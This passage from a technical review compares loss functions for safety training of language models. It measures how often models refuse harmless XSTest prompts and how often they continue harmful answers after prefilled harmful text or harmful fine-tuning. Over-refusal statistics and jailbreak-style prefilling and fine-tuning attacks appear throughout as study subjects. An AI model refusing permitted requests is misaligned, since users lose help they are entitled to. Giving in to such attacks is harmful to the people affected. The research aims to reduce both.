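At the first differing token, the first term pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, as DPO does. Suan mainly changes how long each pair keeps contributing. As written, the loss also depends heavily on length. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and every token has a probability of 0.5. The refusal's log-probability is higher by about 49, so the pair gets almost no weight. If short refusals are often paired with long compliant answers, this could be one reason Suan causes less over-refusal.

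The comparison somewhat favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose $\tau$ partly by looking at over-refusal on XSTest but used default settings for the other methods.

Gemma-2 showed likelihood displacement under both DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan kept the chosen responses closer to the reference model. Yet Gemma-2 had the lowest over-refusal of the eight models after DPO. Without likelihood curves for the other seven, it is unclear whether models with more displacement refuse more harmless requests.

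Higher over-refusal after DPO does not by itself show that the refusal prefix is the cause, since stock refusals are rare in PKU-SafeRLHF and the experiment did not vary openings or topics. In one example, the user asks how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. Mistral trained with DPO begins with a refusal prefix, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide any advice". Mistral trained with SafeDPO claims, without a refusal prefix, that such a virus is impossible. Both models may have reacted to the word "virus".

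### Skewed data as a rival explanation

Over-refusal could also arise even if the prefix plays no special role. If most training prompts about drugs should be refused, any method that fits the data well may teach a model to refuse questions about drugs. In *Refuse without Refusal*, models trained on rationales alone still refused 25% to 35% of the harmless XSTest prompts, even though their safety examples contained no refusal statements.

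The same paper also reports a test in which the researchers put a few example responses to harmful requests into a base model's prompt. Llama refused 48% of the XSTest prompts when the examples contained statements and rationales, and 19% when they contained only rationales. The wording of refusals can therefore affect over-refusal even without fine-tuning.

Skewed topics cannot fully explain over-refusal. All versions of the training data in *Refuse without Refusal* had the same prompts, yet adding a refusal statement to the rationales roughly doubled over-refusal on XSTest. The Index SLM comparison of human-written and self-generated refusals also suggests that the form of a refusal matters in DPO, although it gives no rates. The loss seems to matter too, since DPO led to more than three times as much over-refusal on XSTest as IPO or Suan with pairs from the same dataset.

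The models in that last comparison were not equally safe. On AdvBench, Suan's models gave harmful responses twice as often as DPO's, and IPO's did so four times as often as DPO's. IPO also pushes the two logits at the first differing token in opposite directions, so it may over-refuse less simply because it changed the models less. Stopping DPO earlier might have had a similar effect.

DPO could still tie cues to prefixes more strongly than SFT does, because its push at the first token where the two responses differ does not weaken directly as "Sorry" becomes more likely. Researchers could test this by repeating the keyword experiment with both methods, using the same refusals as SFT targets and as chosen responses in DPO. They would train both models until they refuse equally many harmful requests, then compare the probability of the refusal prefix after harmless prompts with and without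 the keyword. Training on harmless prompts that contain the keyword, with a refusal as the rejected response, would show whether the tie can be undone.

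## Tests of altered losses and training data

When learning concentrates on the opening of a response, the model may continue a harmful answer once it has begun, and it may refuse harmless requests that mention a sensitive topic. If concentration causes these faults, spreading the learning over more of the response should reduce both. In experiments, this has greatly reduced the continuation of harmful answers but barely changed over-refusal, which seems to respond better to training on harmless requests.

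### Training a model to return to a refusal

Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples" from a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the instruction and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, and learns to continue with the refusal. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right].$$

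Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to ordinary instructions $x'$ to keep its other behaviour the same. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, used 256 harmful instructions and started from the Llama-2 chat model, which already refused most harmful requests. The method is SFT, so it uses no rejected responses.

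Lyu and colleagues' theory assumes that late tokens are predictable, which is not true of recovery examples. "I cannot" is very unlikely in the middle of a set of instructions, so the $1-p$ factor in its gradient is close to 1 however late it appears. Young's recovery penalty is a separate term in the objective meant to produce the same behaviour.

After this training, the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers was much higher than for the original chat model. To check whether the model had become safer, Qi and colleagues measured how often it gave a harmful response when they started the response with harmful text. The table gives these percentages for different limits on $k$ during training.

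| Largest $k$ in training | After 5 harmful tokens | After 20 | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

The model recovers best at about the depths it trained on. The version with a limit of 5 differs from the others only in depth, so it serves as a control for additional safety training in general. It still gave harmful responses 41.8% of the time after 40 tokens. The original model's weakness at later positions therefore comes largely from a lack of training there. Some of the learning also carries over to greater depths. With a limit of 25, the rate of harmful responses after 160 tokens was less than half the rate without recovery training.

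Recovery training had little effect on general performance. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores on five other benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. The model's safety also held up better under later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a harmless database task, the original model gave harmful responses to 15.4% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model to 3.8%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the recovery-trained model's rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. Qi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal or try recovery examples with DPO.

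### Holding the opening in place

Qi and colleagues also ran the opposite test. If a model's safety depends mostly on its first few tokens, keeping those predictions fixed during later fine-tuning should preserve it. They replaced the SFT loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. If a token's log-probability has risen by $g_t$ since then, this loss multiplies its SFT gradient by $2\sigma(-\beta_t g_t)$. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely, much like DPO's pair weight, but each position has its own factor.

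They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 3, its factor is 0.005 if $\beta_t$ is 2 and 0.85 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. Learning therefore nearly stops at positions 2 to 5 but slows only slightly at later ones.

After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this loss, which strongly constrained only the first five tokens, Llama-2 gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time. With $\beta_t$ set to 0.1 for every token, the rate was 86.2%, about the same as with ordinary SFT. Setting it to 2 for every token kept the rate at 0.5% but also prevented useful learning. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the model solved only 2.1% of them with this setting, compared with 37.4% when the strong constraint covered only the opening. Constraining five tokens was therefore enough to preserve most of the effect of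 the safety training. However, Llama-2's safety training used SFT and RLHF, so the result does not show what would have happened with DPO.

### DOOR: separate terms for refusing and unlearning

Zhao and colleagues compared recovery training with DPO. They also proposed a loss called Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), which splits the two things DPO does with a refusal pair into separate terms:

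$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is SFT on recovery examples, where $y^+$ is the refusal and $y^-$ is the harmful response. The second term, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the harmful response less likely and does not involve the refusal. Unlike DPO's loss, the SFT term has no pair weight, and Zhao and colleagues say its effective learning rate is therefore always 1.

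The push at the first differing token qualifies this claim. Call the refusal's token there $a$ and the harmful response's token $b$. If $u$ is the harmful response's log-probability gain over the reference model, the second term has a weight of $w = 2\sigma(\beta u)$. Without a harmful beginning, the combined push on the logits is

$$(\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{p}) - w(\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{e}_a - w\,\mathbf{e}_b - (1-w)\,\mathbf{p}.$$

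At the start $w$ is 1, so the push has the same form as DPO's, $\mathbf{e}_a - \mathbf{e}_b$. As the harmful response becomes less likely, $w$ falls towards 0, leaving only the SFT push. If "Sorry" has reached a probability of 0.9 and $w$ is 0.1, the push on its logit is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. Learning at the opening therefore slows in DOOR because the model already refuses, whereas in DPO it slows when any part of the pair produces a large margin.

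The harmful beginnings make the greater difference. After a few tokens of the harmful response, the first term raises the probability of a refusal token, and the second lowers the probability of the next harmful token in the same context. Each recovery example therefore acts like a refusal pair whose two responses first differ at a later token.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. The chat models wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote the harmful responses. The table gives percentages. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning, and W-DOOR is a version of DOOR that weights the refusal tokens.

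| Model | Further training | Harmful after a harmful beginning | Harmful in long conversations | Correct, HellaSwag | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 54.7 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| | SFT with recovery examples | 7.1 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| | DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| | DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 34.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
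| | SFT with recovery examples | 1.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| | DPO | 6.0 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| | DOOR | 0.9 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

Most of DOOR's improvement after a harmful beginning comes from SFT on recovery examples, and its second term adds little. DPO improved less, and Zhao and colleagues found that it also benefited less than SFT from recovery examples. They used a $\beta$ of 0.5. At the more common 0.1, DPO's pair weight would have shrunk more slowly, and the gap between DPO and SFT might have been smaller.

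Their KL curves come closer to testing DPO than comparisons of finished chat models do, because all the methods start from the same chat model. On the training data, DPO and NPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while the recovery-trained models changed more at every depth. After a harmful beginning, DPO left refusal tokens less likely than in the original model.

NPO produced the same concentration without training on any refusals, so the concentration can be explained without training that raises the probability of "Sorry". A chat model that already refuses gives the opening of a harmful response a low probability, and the loss pushes strongly down on unlikely tokens. Zhao and colleagues compare DPO with SFT on recovery examples, so their comparison does not show whether DPO concentrates learning more than ordinary SFT would.

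### Extra weight on refusal tokens

W-DOOR multiplies the loss on each refusal token by a weight $\omega_t = (q_t / r_t)^{1/\tau}$, where $r_t$ is the token's probability under the reference model and $q_t$ is its probability under an ideally safe model. Zhao and colleagues approximate the safe model with one trained with DPO, so tokens that DPO made more likely get more weight. With $\tau$ at 5, as in the table, a token whose probability DPO raised from 0.02 to 0.9 has a weight of 2.1, and one whose probability it halved has a weight of 0.87.

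The weights emphasize refusal tokens in recovery examples, where the refusal begins after harmful text of varying length. Learning therefore becomes more concentrated on words such as "cannot" but still covers many positions. Zhao and colleagues' examples support this reading. The weights pick out words like "cannot" after a harmful beginning, but mostly miss the words that express the refusal when there is no such beginning. The results after a harmful beginning suggest that safety suffers when a model learns to refuse only at the first position, and that focusing on a few refusal words does no harm in this setting.

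In both models, training with W-DOOR raised the refusal rate on XSTest prompts to 3.3 percentage points above the rate with DOOR, and also above the original model's rate. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the approach avoids excessive refusals. The increase is consistent with the idea that emphasizing the refusal prefix causes over-refusal, but with 350 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Zhao and colleagues also describe all 350 prompts as safe, but XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts. If the rest were unsafe, some of the refusals were correct.

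They suggest that short beginnings may cause the over-refusal. A beginning such as "Step 1:" contains nothing harmful, so a model that learns to refuse after it may also break off harmless answers. Longer training reduced both over-refusal and harmful responses, which suggests that reducing one need not increase the other.

Recovery SFT and DOOR cut harmful continuations by 87% to 97% but changed refusals on XSTest by at most 2.2 points. This makes sense if harmful continuations and refusals of harmless requests arise at different points in a response. The first token usually determines whether a model refuses a harmless request, and training the model to recover from a harmful beginning does not teach it which requests are harmless.

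### Penalising tokens that the base model prefers

Bach and colleagues tried to change later predictions without recovery examples. On harmful responses, they find the 100 tokens whose logits in the base model most exceed those in the aligned model, and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of these tokens' logits. To preserve other abilities, they also train the model on maths problems to match a teacher whose logits are

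$$1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}} = z_{\text{aligned}} + 0.2\,(z_{\text{aligned}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

The teacher thus exaggerates by a fifth whatever separates the aligned model from its base.

After a harmful beginning, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5 and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points. Bach and colleagues report a comparison with recovery examples only for Llama-2, where those examples gave a rate of 0.8%, so the two methods were about equally effective. They don't report over-refusal rates or a comparison with DPO.

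It is less clear why the penalty works. Penalizing a squared logit pulls the logit towards zero, which makes the token less likely only if the logit is positive. Many of the tokens are also line breaks and punctuation. In a related test without training, Bach and colleagues lowered the logits of tokens favored by the base model as each response was generated. Harmful responses fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the KL divergence from the base model rose to between 6 and 10 over the first 19 positions. The method itself raises the divergence by moving predictions away from the base model at every step, so only the drop in harmful responses is evidence of greater safety.

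### Smaller penalties on useful rejected tokens

*GAW-PO* keeps the DPO loss and the preference pairs but changes how strongly it penalises each rejected token. It compares the token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two inner products, the token's weight is

$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

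A token whose gradient points in the same direction as the preferred behaviour gets a smaller penalty. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In DPO, every weight is 1.

At the first differing token, the push has the same form as in DOOR, $\mathbf{e}_a - w\,\mathbf{e}_b - (1-w)\,\mathbf{p}$. If $w$ is 0.5 and "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9, the push on "Sorry" is 0.55 instead of 1. Tokens in a shared prefix would also get a positive push, because the penalty no longer cancels the reward. This positive push could help when both responses are refusals, as might the weaker penalty in *DPO-Shift*.

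None of its 11 benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, tests this. Training used about 209,000 general preference pairs. The average score rose from 41.0 with DPO to 42.0 with *GAW-PO*. The difference was much larger at $\beta = 0.002$, where DPO lost almost all of its performance and *GAW-PO* reached 47.8. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones, so weaker penalties alone do not explain the gain.

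Refusal data could also create a problem for the method. If most chosen responses are refusals, their average gradient raises the probability of "Sorry". A pair whose rejected response is a needless refusal would then penalise "Sorry" less, even though the pair is meant to penalise it.

### Pairs that reject a needless refusal

Developers can counter over-refusal with pairs like NVIDIA's, in which the rejected response is a needless refusal of a safe prompt. If the helpful answer to the balloon question begins with "To" and the refusal begins with "Sorry", the pair pushes the logit of "To" by +1 and that of "Sorry" by −1 at the first differing token. A refusal pair instead raises the logit of "Sorry".

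Other training on safe prompts opposes refusals less directly. SFT on the same helpful answer pushes the logit of "Sorry" down by the token's current probability, such as 0.7 if the model usually refuses or 0.02 if it rarely does. A DPO pair with two helpful answers does not push that logit at the first token where the answers differ. A large amount of general preference data may therefore do little to offset refusal pairs.

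The pair weight helps direct learning toward prompts where refusals have spread. If training on harmful prompts has shifted the balloon pair's margin to −4 and the house pair's margin has reached 7, their weights at a $\beta$ of 0.5 are $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and $\sigma(-3.5) = 0.03$. The balloon pair then has about 30 times the influence of the house pair. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.33, so the balloon pair has less than twice the influence.

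Too many such pairs can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the earlier example with three-entry hidden vectors, training on one refusal of the house prompt and one answer to the balloon prompt left a net push of 1 towards "Sorry" after the house prompt. With two balloon pairs for each house pair, that push becomes $3 - 2 \times 2 = -1$, so the first update makes refusal of the house prompt less likely. Later updates can correct this as the house pair's weight grows, if the model represents harmful intent separately from wording.

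*EVOREFUSE* (2025) reports the clearest measured effect. It uses an evolutionary search to find harmless instructions that models tend to refuse. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 examples built this way reduced over-refusal by 29.85% with SFT and by 45.96% with DPO, and the model remained safe. A larger reduction with DPO would be expected if its pairs reject refusals at full strength, but DPO also trains on a rejected response for every prompt, and this additional data may explain part of the difference.

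In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, DPO reduced over-refusal, but it may have done so by undoing much of what SFT taught. After SFT on the human-corrected Hausa data, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO lowered this to 11.0%. With additional machine-translated data, the rate fell from 24.5% to the same 11.0%. The paper credits DPO with teaching the model more precisely when to refuse. But before any of this training, the model refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts, and the quality of its refusals was about as low as after DPO.

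*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reduces over-refusal without further training, by adjusting the probabilities of refusal tokens while the model generates its response.

### Explained refusals in place of flat ones

Developers can also change what a refusal looks like. Li and colleagues used refusals generated by their SFT model instead of human-written ones, but did not publish refusal rates. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) places refusals in a longer response that supplies the information needed for the decision. It also changes the weight of harmful examples in training, and reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal.

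With DPO, the effect should depend on the rejected response. If the chosen response is an explanation and the rejected one complies, DPO pushes up the probability of the explanation's first word. That word varies with the request, so the pushes from different pairs reinforce each other less than they do when the chosen responses begin with "Sorry".

If the rejected response is a flat refusal, both responses refuse. Training on the pair then makes the model less likely to say "Sorry" after a harmful prompt, and its safety depends on how well it learns the explanation in the chosen response. Training on pairs of refusals can make a model comply more often. A developer replacing flat refusals this way would therefore have reason to use the remedies that Razin and colleagues tested, such as adding an SFT term on the explanation or filtering pairs by CHES score.
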